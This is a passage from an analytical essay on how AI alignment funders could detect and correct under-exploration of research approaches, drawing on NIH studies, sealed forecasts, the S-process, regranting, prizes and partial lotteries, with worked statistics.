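Applicants just above and just below the funding line have almost the same scores, so large differences in their later work probably come from the funding decision itself. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compares these two groups among junior scientists who applied for NIH project grants between 1990 and 2005. The groups were alike beforehand on every characteristic measured. Over the next five years, 16.1 percent of the papers by applicants who narrowly missed a grant were among the top 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for those who narrowly won one.

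The main bias is that the comparison covers only people who stayed. A year after the decision, the near-miss group had about 11 percent fewer scientists still active in the NIH system. Wang and colleagues tested whether this explained the near-misses' better results by removing near-winners with many papers and few hits until the two groups had lost equal shares, and the near-misses still did better. But a funder should also count the people who left. Both groups published about the same number of papers per active scientist. If those who left published nothing, the near-misses' 21 percent lead in hits falls to less than 10 percent when counted per original applicant.

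Narrow winners did no better than near-misses, which suggests that the NIH could have swapped some of them without loss. This result is weaker evidence about untried ideas, because reviewers give very novel proposals much lower scores, and many fall too far below the funding line to be included in the comparison.

Alignment funders also have small samples. Manifund reports that in the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 applications and 33 projects received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects were not funded. Those projects are a natural comparison group for the funded ones. But if the true success rate were 30 percent in both groups, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points.

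#### Grants that divided reviewers

A funder can also check whether proposals that divided its reviewers turned out better or worse than others with the same average score. If they turned out better, the funder is probably missing good ideas by averaging scores. The main source of bias is looking only at funded grants, because a proposal with one enthusiast and three sceptics usually fails, and the divided proposals that won funding are therefore unusual. A study that Wang cites found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations, but it covered only the 227 funded projects out of 2,063 applications.

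In Wang's data on rejected conference papers, choosing the papers reviewers disagreed about most beat a lottery by 6.7 citation percentiles in 2021 but lost to it by 3.1 in 2024. A funder that checked only one year could have concluded that either method was better. Disagreement is also a poor proxy for novelty. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as often over novel papers as over conventional ones.

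#### What other funders backed

If another funder later backs a rejected project, at least one informed person thought the rejection was a mistake. Open Philanthropy tested this with applicants the NIH had turned down in its 2016 competition for high-risk research. The NIH invited all of them to send their proposals to Open Philanthropy, and more than half did. Open Philanthropy funded four of the 120 proposals for a total of $10.8 million (Youngs 2017, *Our ‘Second Chance’ Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*).

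The two funders' judgements had little in common. About half of the proposals that Open Philanthropy took to its second stage had failed to advance at the NIH, and so had about half of those it dropped. This comparison is biased mainly because funders want different things. Open Philanthropy was looking for the largest humanitarian benefit, while the NIH wanted research that could overturn a field's basic ideas, so their disagreement does not show that either chose badly. Youngs also found many of the proposals rather conventional, and suspected that applicants had avoided risky ideas to get past the NIH panel. If so, a funder that reviews rejected proposals will miss the ideas that applicants were afraid to submit.

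Alignment has at least one striking case of later backing. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people with their own grant budgets gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while it was raising money. A fair test would count all early grants, including those that failed, and the number of successful projects that a larger funder had first turned down. It would also have to discount the absence of grants from funders who take Coefficient Giving's advice.

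### Sealed bets on emerging topics

All these checks are retrospective, and people who know how things turned out can choose categories and measures to fit the outcome. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) proposes a protocol to prevent this. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster fixes a date, a list of candidate topics, a rule for success and a comparison with chance. The forecaster then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. The forecast can stay private until it is judged.

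Gracia designed the protocol to test a program that detects emerging topics in biomedicine. The success rule counts records in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. If n(Y) is the number of records on a topic in year Y, a topic listed in June of that year is a "champion" when

n(Y+3) ≥ 3 × n(Y−1) and n(Y+3) ≥ 100

and a failure when n(Y+3) is at most 0.7 × n(Y−1). Only 1.4 percent of all the topics Gracia tracked became champions. Among the candidates that the program had narrowed down, 20.2 percent did. A funder with a 20 percent success rate would therefore look brilliant against the whole literature and ordinary against the candidates, which is why the protocol draws its chance comparison from the candidates.

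In a secondary study of past data, Gracia applied the same rule to eight research funders. For each year from 2017 to 2022, the study identified the candidates a funder had already named in at least one grant and counted how many became champions.

| Funder | Champions | Failures | Champions relative to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | 34.8% | 21.7% | 1.73 |
| European Commission | 27.0% | 9.9% | 1.34 |
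| Wellcome | 25.5% | 10.0% | 1.26 |
| French National Research Agency | 25.2% | 10.6% | 1.25 |
| US National Science Foundation | 24.9% | 11.1% | 1.24 |
| UK Research and Innovation | 24.7% | 10.4% | 1.22 |
| Gates Foundation | 22.8% | 18.6% | 1.13 |
| NIH | 20.8% | 12.3% | 1.03 |
| All candidates | 20.2% | 13.0% | 1.00 |

Gracia decided in advance to count a funder as choosing better than chance if its ratio reached 1.5. Only the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative passed. Its sample was by far the smallest, most of its champions came from one area (single-cell biology and spatial transcriptomics), and its topics failed more often than average. Gracia calls the result a successful bet on one theme rather than a sign of general skill.

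The ratio measures how selective a funder is, so the NIH's low ratio does not mean that it explores too little. A funder that backed every candidate would score 1, and large public funders back a large share of them. Gracia also examined the 63 champions that the detection program had found. The NIH had named 56 of them in grants before the program listed them, typically by almost five years, and it eventually funded all 63. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had named four beforehand, though its published grants begin only in 2018. For detecting under-exploration, the number of eventual successes that a funder backed early is more useful than the ratio.

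A high ratio could even indicate caution. Of the topics Wellcome had first funded at least five years before the June date, 18.2 percent became champions, compared with 31.9 percent of those first funded less than two years before it. The difference is close to noise, but if it is real, a funder could raise its ratio by waiting until a topic had begun to grow.

Gracia warns that the study is exploratory and does not evaluate the funders. It matched topics to grants by exact name, so it missed grants that described a topic in other words, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The success rule measures growth, so a topic that is only briefly popular can count as a success. Gracia also has a financial interest in the company that sells the program's lists, and has not published how the program picks candidates, so outsiders cannot reproduce the base rate. The real sealed bets, six lists of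 twenty topics, will be scored in early 2029 and early 2030.

### A version for alignment

An alignment funder could keep the protocol's structure but would need different candidates and a different success rule. It could ask ten researchers from different parts of the field to nominate four approaches each, because a list drawn up by its own staff would leave out approaches they had never heard of. Grantmakers would then record which of the 40 they expected to succeed and which they had funded, and seal the file.

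Counting papers would be a poor test of success. Agent foundations had about eight conference papers in 2025, so its output could triple and still fall far short of 100. A large funder can also make a topic grow by paying for it. Resolution's grant will probably produce many papers on alignment theory, so a rule based on growth would credit Coefficient Giving for its own spending. Independent assessors could instead judge whether an approach had produced a result that other groups now use, or had failed clearly enough to save others the effort of trying it. The assessors should write down their criteria when the funder seals its list.

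One round would not prove much. If eight of the 40 approaches succeeded and the funder had backed ten, it would have picked two successful approaches by chance on average, and four or more about 9 percent of the time. The funder would need five to be fairly confident that it had done better than chance. Three years is also a long wait for anyone who expects advanced AI soon, though an interim verdict after one year could at least identify approaches that had produced nothing to assess.

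The funder would learn most by comparing approaches it barely chose with those it barely passed over. Approaches have a harder time succeeding without its money, so if the ones it passed over did as well as the ones it funded, it would have good reason to move money towards them.

### Gaps in the data

Few alignment funders publish the proposals they reject. Manifund is an exception, since anyone can read the unfunded proposals on its platform. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes plans for a public database of projects that need money. Because Coefficient Giving mostly finds its own grants, many of the approaches it passes over never produce an application. To run these checks, its staff would have to record which ideas they considered and dropped, and why.

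Records of successful grants are incomplete too. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database omits its grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which together roughly equal the $240.6 million the database lists for its AI fund so far in 2026. A diversity score calculated from that list would miss about half the money. Past entries also change. The 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's general catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million in mid-September 2026 to $85 million a month later, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Anyone measuring diversity should therefore save a dated copy of the data.

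Other funders disclose less. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Lightcone Commons had published a list of its 2026 grants by 1 November. Trace, the most comprehensive public database, covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, but it itemises only 9 percent of the total it estimates for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Manifund warns that most of Trace's subject tags were assigned by AI and may be wrong. The tags also describe broad cause areas, so someone would still have to sort the alignment grants by approach.

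Privacy is a reasonable objection to publishing rejections, since being named as a failed applicant could damage someone's career. The NIH avoided this problem in 2016 by forwarding Open Philanthropy's invitation to applicants and letting them decide whether to share their proposals. An alignment funder could give applicants the same choice by asking on its application form whether it may share rejected proposals with other funders and with researchers who study funding.

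## How a funder could correct under-exploration

A funder that finds it has been passing over good approaches can change course within its existing budget. It can let other people decide how to spend some of the money, or pay for results instead of plans. Alignment funders already use several such methods, though it is rarely clear whether they widen the range of research.

### A reserved budget

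The simplest method is to set aside a share of each year's money for approaches the funder barely supports. For Coefficient Giving, a 5 percent reserve would be about $50 million in 2026, enough for 100 teams at $500,000 each. People outside the main programme should choose the teams, because the staff who left these approaches underfunded may not see the gap.

A reserve achieves nothing if staff relabel ordinary grants as exploratory. To prevent this, the funder can define "untried" in advance, for example as any approach that has received less than 1 percent of the funder's past spending. Staff may also leave the reserve unspent, as officers at the US National Science Foundation did when they could fund risky ideas without outside review. The funder could prevent this by giving any unspent money to independent grantmakers at the end of the year.

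### Regranting

In regranting, a donor gives several people separate budgets, and each person makes grants alone. Manifund hosts regrantors on its public platform, where about 167 projects received $7.05 million from all donors from January to 1 November 2026. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads the Falcon Fund, which has $500,000 for grants of mostly $25,000 to $150,000. The fund aims to decide within about a week, and by late September it had made five grants totaling $140,000.

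An unusual project needs support from only one regrantor, and a bad grant wastes little money. But regrantors tend to hear about projects from people they know. If the host picks regrantors from one social circle, they will all miss the same researchers.

Larger intermediaries can have a similar problem. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz expects that many new AI donors will by default give their money to bureaucratic, conservative regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes. He was promoting an alternative he takes part in, but his prediction is plausible for busy donors who know little about the field.

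### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a more elaborate method, the S-process, to combine several people's judgements without averaging them. Part-time recommenders, who change from year to year, study the applications. For each applicant, they each draw a curve showing how much good they think the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Software then allocates each successive dollar to the applicant with whom it is expected to do the most good.

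Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. The first dollar to group A is worth 10 units, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. For group B, the value starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $300,000. The software gives A $250,000 and B $50,000, because at that point another dollar is worth 5 units in either group.

Funders draw similar curves for the recommenders to set how much money they give on each one's advice. A project that one recommender rates highly and the others ignore can therefore still get money, as long as a funder trusts that recommender.

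Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round normally need a quick grant from one of its roughly 40 "speculators". Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do. According to the fund, over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculator's grant. The speculators share a budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began, and approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026.

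Unusual ideas should have a good chance when any one of forty people can say yes, but these people's judgements are probably less varied than you would expect from a group that size. Jaan Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses them, and they are supposed to weigh Tallinn's priorities alongside their own reasoning.

### How the 2026 round strained the process

The 2026 main round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but the fund still expected recommenders to spend about 30 hours. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a post by one of the six recommenders in the main track, criticises a task that required glancing at 150 to 200 applications in an hour and scoring each one. That allows about 20 seconds per application, which is hardly enough time to understand an idea the recommender doesn't already recognise.

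The post also describes unreliable software and curves that did not match people's views. One recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after a colleague objected. Another participant, who may have drawn those curves, replied that the curves made more sense in context but agreed with the general criticism.

A reply from the fund's side disputed some details. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals, they divided the work among themselves, and a bug that blocked the scoring task affected three proposals. The reply also defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract more careless applications. Mowshowitz, a four-time recommender, found the specific criticisms valid and thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, but viewed it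 positively overall. Even the critical post includes a guess that the fund's choices achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

The fund had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million, including $2 million to $4 million through a "Freedom Track" concerned with AI and concentrated authority. Manifund reports that the round's recommendations totaled $63.13 million. The Freedom Track, with three recommenders, accounted for $31.22 million, or about half, while the main track, with six, accounted for $13.49 million. The funders may have had good reasons for this division, but it shows that estimating a budget for a category does not reserve the money. A funder that wants to protect money for untried approaches has to commit to the amount before it sees the applications.

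The most serious dispute was over who could stop a grant. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, says it may decline to facilitate grants that it thinks could do more harm than good. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 contentious proposals. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that this panel was only advisory, but that the company had wrongly told speculators and recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive, took responsibility and acknowledged delays, a backlash from some evaluators, and cases in which the company did not facilitate grants that evaluators had recommended.

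Five of the nine organisations remain anonymous. The company invited organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and preferred those active in the same areas as the proposed grants. These organisations know the risks well, but they may also be judging their competitors. An applicant with an unusual approach has good reason to worry about a secret opinion from an established group.

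### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses the same basic method with fewer requirements. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise. Any number of donors can join a round, and they see most evaluations before committing money. Donors can follow evaluators, bring their own evaluators, or choose projects themselves.

*Lightcone Commons*, the launch announcement, explains that donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor is giving away $10 million and would put up to $90,000 into a project, while another is giving away $5 million and would put in up to $150,000. They split the first $90,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $60,000. The project gets $150,000, the amount its strongest supporter wanted, rather than the $120,000 it would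 have received if the two limits had been averaged.

The platform also lets donors give "direct grantors" a budget for immediate grants. If a project later wins money in a round, the first dollars repay the grantor's budget. Early support therefore costs a grantor little if they correctly predict what the evaluators will like, but they get no automatic repayment if they back something the evaluators don't like. As a result, the arrangement rewards funding projects early more reliably than it rewards funding original ones.

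Evaluators can see one another's rankings by default, so an early opinion from a respected evaluator could sway the others unless they all rank the projects before seeing anyone else's rankings. Evaluators also earn 2 percent of the money donated on their advice, which gives them some reason to please donors.

The first round came to about $45 million, compared with an expected $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons has since published the results. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a researcher rejected by the latter who applies to Lightcone Commons will have some different judges, but much of the money will come from the same donors.

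### Small grants with larger ones to follow

Staged funding lets a funder try many ideas without paying for all of them in full. BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. Its newer Seed Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months, usually after about four weeks of review. BlueDot also offers introductions to larger funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview.

Suppose one in twenty ideas is good, and developing an idea costs $500,000. Funding all twenty in full would cost $10 million for one good project. Suppose instead that the funder first gives each idea a $20,000 trial, which 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones pass. An average of 2.7 ideas would go on to full funding. The total cost would be $1.75 million for an average of 0.8 good projects, or about $2.2 million per good project.

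The saving depends on how well the trial separates good ideas from bad ones. If half of the good ideas and half of the bad ones pass, each good project costs $10.8 million, slightly more than with no trial. Six months may be enough to test a new training method but not a new theory of agents. The second stage can also undo the variety of projects funded in the first. If only Coefficient Giving can pay for expansion, the same few grantmakers will eventually decide which of a hundred small experiments to expand. A small funder could reduce this risk by keeping enough money to support its best projects for another year or two.

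### Long awards to people

The GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports people instead of set projects, opened in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. It aims to give applicants a decision or an invitation to talk within 21 days, and offers practical support as well as money. At €150,000 per person per year, the full €50 million could support about 110 people for three years or 48 for seven.

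The fund has not published the length or size of its awards, so its long commitment may not give each researcher long-term security. If it does make long awards, it will have less money for newcomers, and a poor choice will take years to correct. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute avoided some of these problems by reviewing its appointments periodically, leniently at first. An alignment funder with short AI timelines could offer one-year grants that are renewed by default.

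The other weakness is in selecting applicants, since someone with an untried approach may have little track record to judge. A sample of their reasoning may then be more useful than a list of their papers.

### Prizes for finished work

A retroactive prize pays for research after it is done. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which also makes ordinary grants, paid $27,000 in such prizes in July 2026 and $48,000 in September. It hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

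*Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2021) makes the best argument for prizes. It assumes that research is valuable when it changes what people believe. A researcher hoping to win a prize can choose a project because they are confident the result will surprise others, but one who needs a grant must first convince reviewers who don't share that confidence.

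They illustrate this with an experiment that would settle whether there is life on Mars. Suppose 70 percent of scientists are sure there is none, 30 percent are sure there is, and the experiment's value is the share of scientists whose minds it changes. A researcher who is sure that life exists expects it to change 70 percent of minds, and so values it at 0.7. Reviewers who consider only what they would learn value it at zero, because each is sure of the answer. If they consider what their colleagues would learn, they value it at 0.42 on average.

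The same reasoning applies to an unpopular research approach. In one version of Gross and Bergstrom's model, someone who gave the true answer a probability of q learns (1 − q)² when an experiment settles the question. Suppose researchers in general give an approach a 10 percent chance of working, while its advocate gives it 90 percent. The expected value of testing it is:

- for the advocate, 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73
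- for reviewers, 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

If everyone thinks both answers to a question are equally likely, the question is worth 0.25 whether an advocate is seeking a grant or a prize. An advocate who needs a grant should therefore propose such a question, and one who expects a prize should test the unpopular approach.

Gross and Bergstrom do not claim that this makes prizes better for science, because the advocate may be wrong. Their model also assumes that people agree on how to interpret a result and that the projects are otherwise equally important. In alignment, people often disagree about whether an experiment on today's AI models is evidence about future ones. When the evidence is not conclusive, judges who are nearly certain that an approach is worthless will dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so a prize gives researchers little reason to challenge a very strong consensus.

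Researchers who compete for prizes also have to pay their own costs up front. Someone who needs $60,000 to do the work and has a 30 percent chance of winning would need a prize of $200,000 to break even on average. The Corrigibility Research Fund's prizes so far total $75,000. They went to existing work, so they can encourage riskier research only if people expect more prizes later. Without money in advance, prizes will mostly attract people with savings or another job.

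A funder would avoid much of this problem by offering a small grant to start and a prize for success. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar outside research. It offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for organising safety inspections between AI companies, and will consider grants to help people prepare such inspections.

### Limits on one funder's share

A grantee can limit its dependence on one funder by capping that funder's share of its budget. If the cap is s and other donors give D dollars, the main funder can give at most

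sD / (1 − s)

Each outside dollar therefore allows the main funder to give three dollars under a cap of three-quarters, one dollar under a cap of one half, and 33 cents under a cap of one quarter. Besides these implicit matches, Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes matching pledges for the same purpose, at rates such as two to one. But according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund explained the details to recommenders only at the very end of the process, and most of them probably did not understand how the pledges worked.

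Caps on a single funder's share of a budget protect established organisations better than they protect new ideas. With a cap of one half, a project needs at least two funders, which is harder for an approach that has only one supporter. Under that cap, for instance, Resolution would have needed $160 million from others to accept its full grant from Coefficient Giving. A funder that wants to explore should therefore exempt organisations from the cap for their first few years and introduce it as they grow.

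If an outside donor who triggers a match is following Coefficient Giving's advice, the grantee gains another donor but no independent assessment of its work.

### Screening out harmful projects

A harmful project should never enter a lottery or reach a regrantor or anyone else who can approve it alone. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's experience suggests that a funder should decide who has a veto and announce it before applications open. It should also screen proposals for harm before evaluators spend months on them.

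Two people could check each proposal separately, and either could stop it. They should consider only whether the work could cause serious harm, for example by making AI more capable or by publishing a method of attack. Two independent checks miss far fewer harmful projects than one, but they also stop more harmless ones. If each person would wrongly stop 5 percent of harmless projects, together they would stop almost 10 percent. Rejected applicants should therefore receive written reasons and a chance to appeal.

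If the screeners also judge whether a project is promising, they become another review panel, and unusual ideas will be less likely to get funded. Lightcone Commons restricts screening further and doesn't let donors or evaluators block one another's grants. It can refuse to process a payment, but the donor can still pay the grantee directly. This protects unpopular ideas but leaves much of the screening to individual donors.

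### Half by rank and half by lot

A funder could try a partial lottery on a round like the one grantmaking.ai ran in 2026. In that round, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects received an average of $30,303. With equal grants, a version that chose half by rank and half by lot could run as follows:

1. Two people screen the 91 endorsed projects for harm. For simplicity, suppose all of them pass.
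2. Reviewers rank the projects and seal the ranking.
3. The top 17 receive grants.
4. A public draw awards 16 more grants among the other 74, giving each a 22 percent chance.
5. Assessors who don't know which projects won follow up all 91 after one year and again after three.

If the ranking is informative, the lottery lowers the expected number of successes, because it replaces the projects ranked 18th to 33rd with a random selection from all those ranked below 17th. The table shows how many of the 33 grants would succeed on average, assuming that one in ten endorsed projects would succeed with funding and that rankings and results follow bell curves.

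| Correlation between ranking and results | All by rank | Half by rank, half by lot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

If reviewers are only slightly better than chance, the lottery yields about 0.25 fewer successful projects than ranking would. If they are quite good, it yields about one fewer, a loss of a sixth of the total. The loss would be smaller if the ranking were biased against untried approaches, and the lottery could even yield more successes.

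In return, the funder would learn two things it could not learn from an ordinary round. It could estimate what the money achieved by comparing the 16 winners of the draw with the 58 losers, as the study of New Zealand's lottery did. It could also test how well the ranking predicted results by comparing those 16 winners with the 17 top-ranked projects, since both groups would have received funding.

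One round is too small to answer either question well. With a success rate of about 10 percent, chance could produce a gap of 17 percentage points between winners and losers. The UK's AI Security Institute could use the same design in its Alignment Project, for which it shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If it awarded 30 grants by rank and 30 by lottery, each of the 71 proposals in the lottery would have a 42 percent chance of funding. Combining the two rounds would reduce the gap that chance could produce to about 10 points, though the Alignment Project's grants are far larger and may have very different effects.

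The draw would also miss good ideas that reviewers never endorsed. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme, which covers many causes, turned down some of its 612 unsuccessful applicants because it could not evaluate their ideas in enough depth. A funder could ask reviewers to mark such proposals "cannot judge" instead of rejecting them, then add those that pass the harm screen to the draw.

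### How many grants a fair test needs

To find out whether a new method of choosing grants beats the old one, a funder could divide its applications at random before anyone reads them. The usual grantmakers would choose from one half and the new method from the other, with the same number and size of grants. The number of grants needed in each half is

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

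where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates under the old and new methods and p is their average. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, by the usual standard of statistical significance.

| What the test measures | Old method | New method | Grants in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful projects | 5% | 10% | 435 |
| Successful projects | 5% | 15% | 141 |
| Projects with a clear result within a year | 30% | 45% | 163 |
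| Grants to untried approaches | 10% | 25% | 100 |

Detecting even a doubling of the success rate, from 5 to 10 percent, would take 870 grants, which would cost $26 million if each were the size of grantmaking.ai's grants. Few alignment funders make nearly that many. The five funders whose 2025 grant counts appear in Manifund's bulletin made 511 grants in total, 232 of them from Coefficient Giving. BlueDot has made more, but many of its grants are very small.

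Several funders could run the same trial and combine their results. Each would compare the two methods within its own applications, so that differences between funders did not distort the results. They would need to agree on what counts as success and follow every grant, which is not standard practice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026), for example, generally does not track what grantees do after it recommends them. Manifund's *Trace* database could hold the shared records.

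A trial that measures intermediate outcomes needs fewer grants and less time. The funder can calculate the share of grants going to untried approaches as soon as it chooses the grants. That share directly shows whether a new method explores more, but not whether the exploration was worthwhile. A clear result within a year, including a clear failure, is better evidence of learning, but this measure would be biased against theories that take longer to develop. Follow-on funding is easy to count, but if Coefficient Giving provides most of it, the trial would partly measure which method best predicts what Coefficient Giving likes to fund.

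### Independent judgement or extra names

A simple formula gives an idea of how much extra deciders add. If N people's judgements have an average correlation of r, together they are worth roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent opinions. The formula measures how much averaging their views would help, so it is only a rough guide when each person can act alone. With a correlation of 0.3, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 40 speculators would be worth 3.1 independent opinions. Doubling their number to 80 would raise this only to 3.2, while choosing 40 people whose correlation was 0.1 would raise it to 8.2. A funder could estimate the correlation by having its grantmakers score the same 50 proposals before they talk to one another.

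| Method | Independent judgement it adds |
|---|---|
| Reserved budget | None, unless new people spend it |
| Regranting | Potentially a lot, if regrantors come from different parts of the field |
| S-process | Some, because recommenders change, but funders choose whom to follow |
| Lightcone Commons | Some new evaluators, but they can see one another's rankings |
| Small staged grants | Some at first; little if the same large funder decides on expansion |
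| Long awards | None from their length; GTR adds a new donor and new staff |
| Retroactive prizes | The researcher's own, when choosing what to work on |
| Share limits and matching | None, if the other donors take the main funder's advice |
| Partial lottery | None, but the draw ignores the reviewers' ranking |

Funders who judge independently may still depend on the same source of money. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth, like AI company employees' donations, depends heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI stocks would reduce the money available for most of these methods at once. One commenter wondered whether this would matter much, since safety funding might be worth far less after a crash. A donor who is less sure of that could pay for several years of exploratory work in advance.
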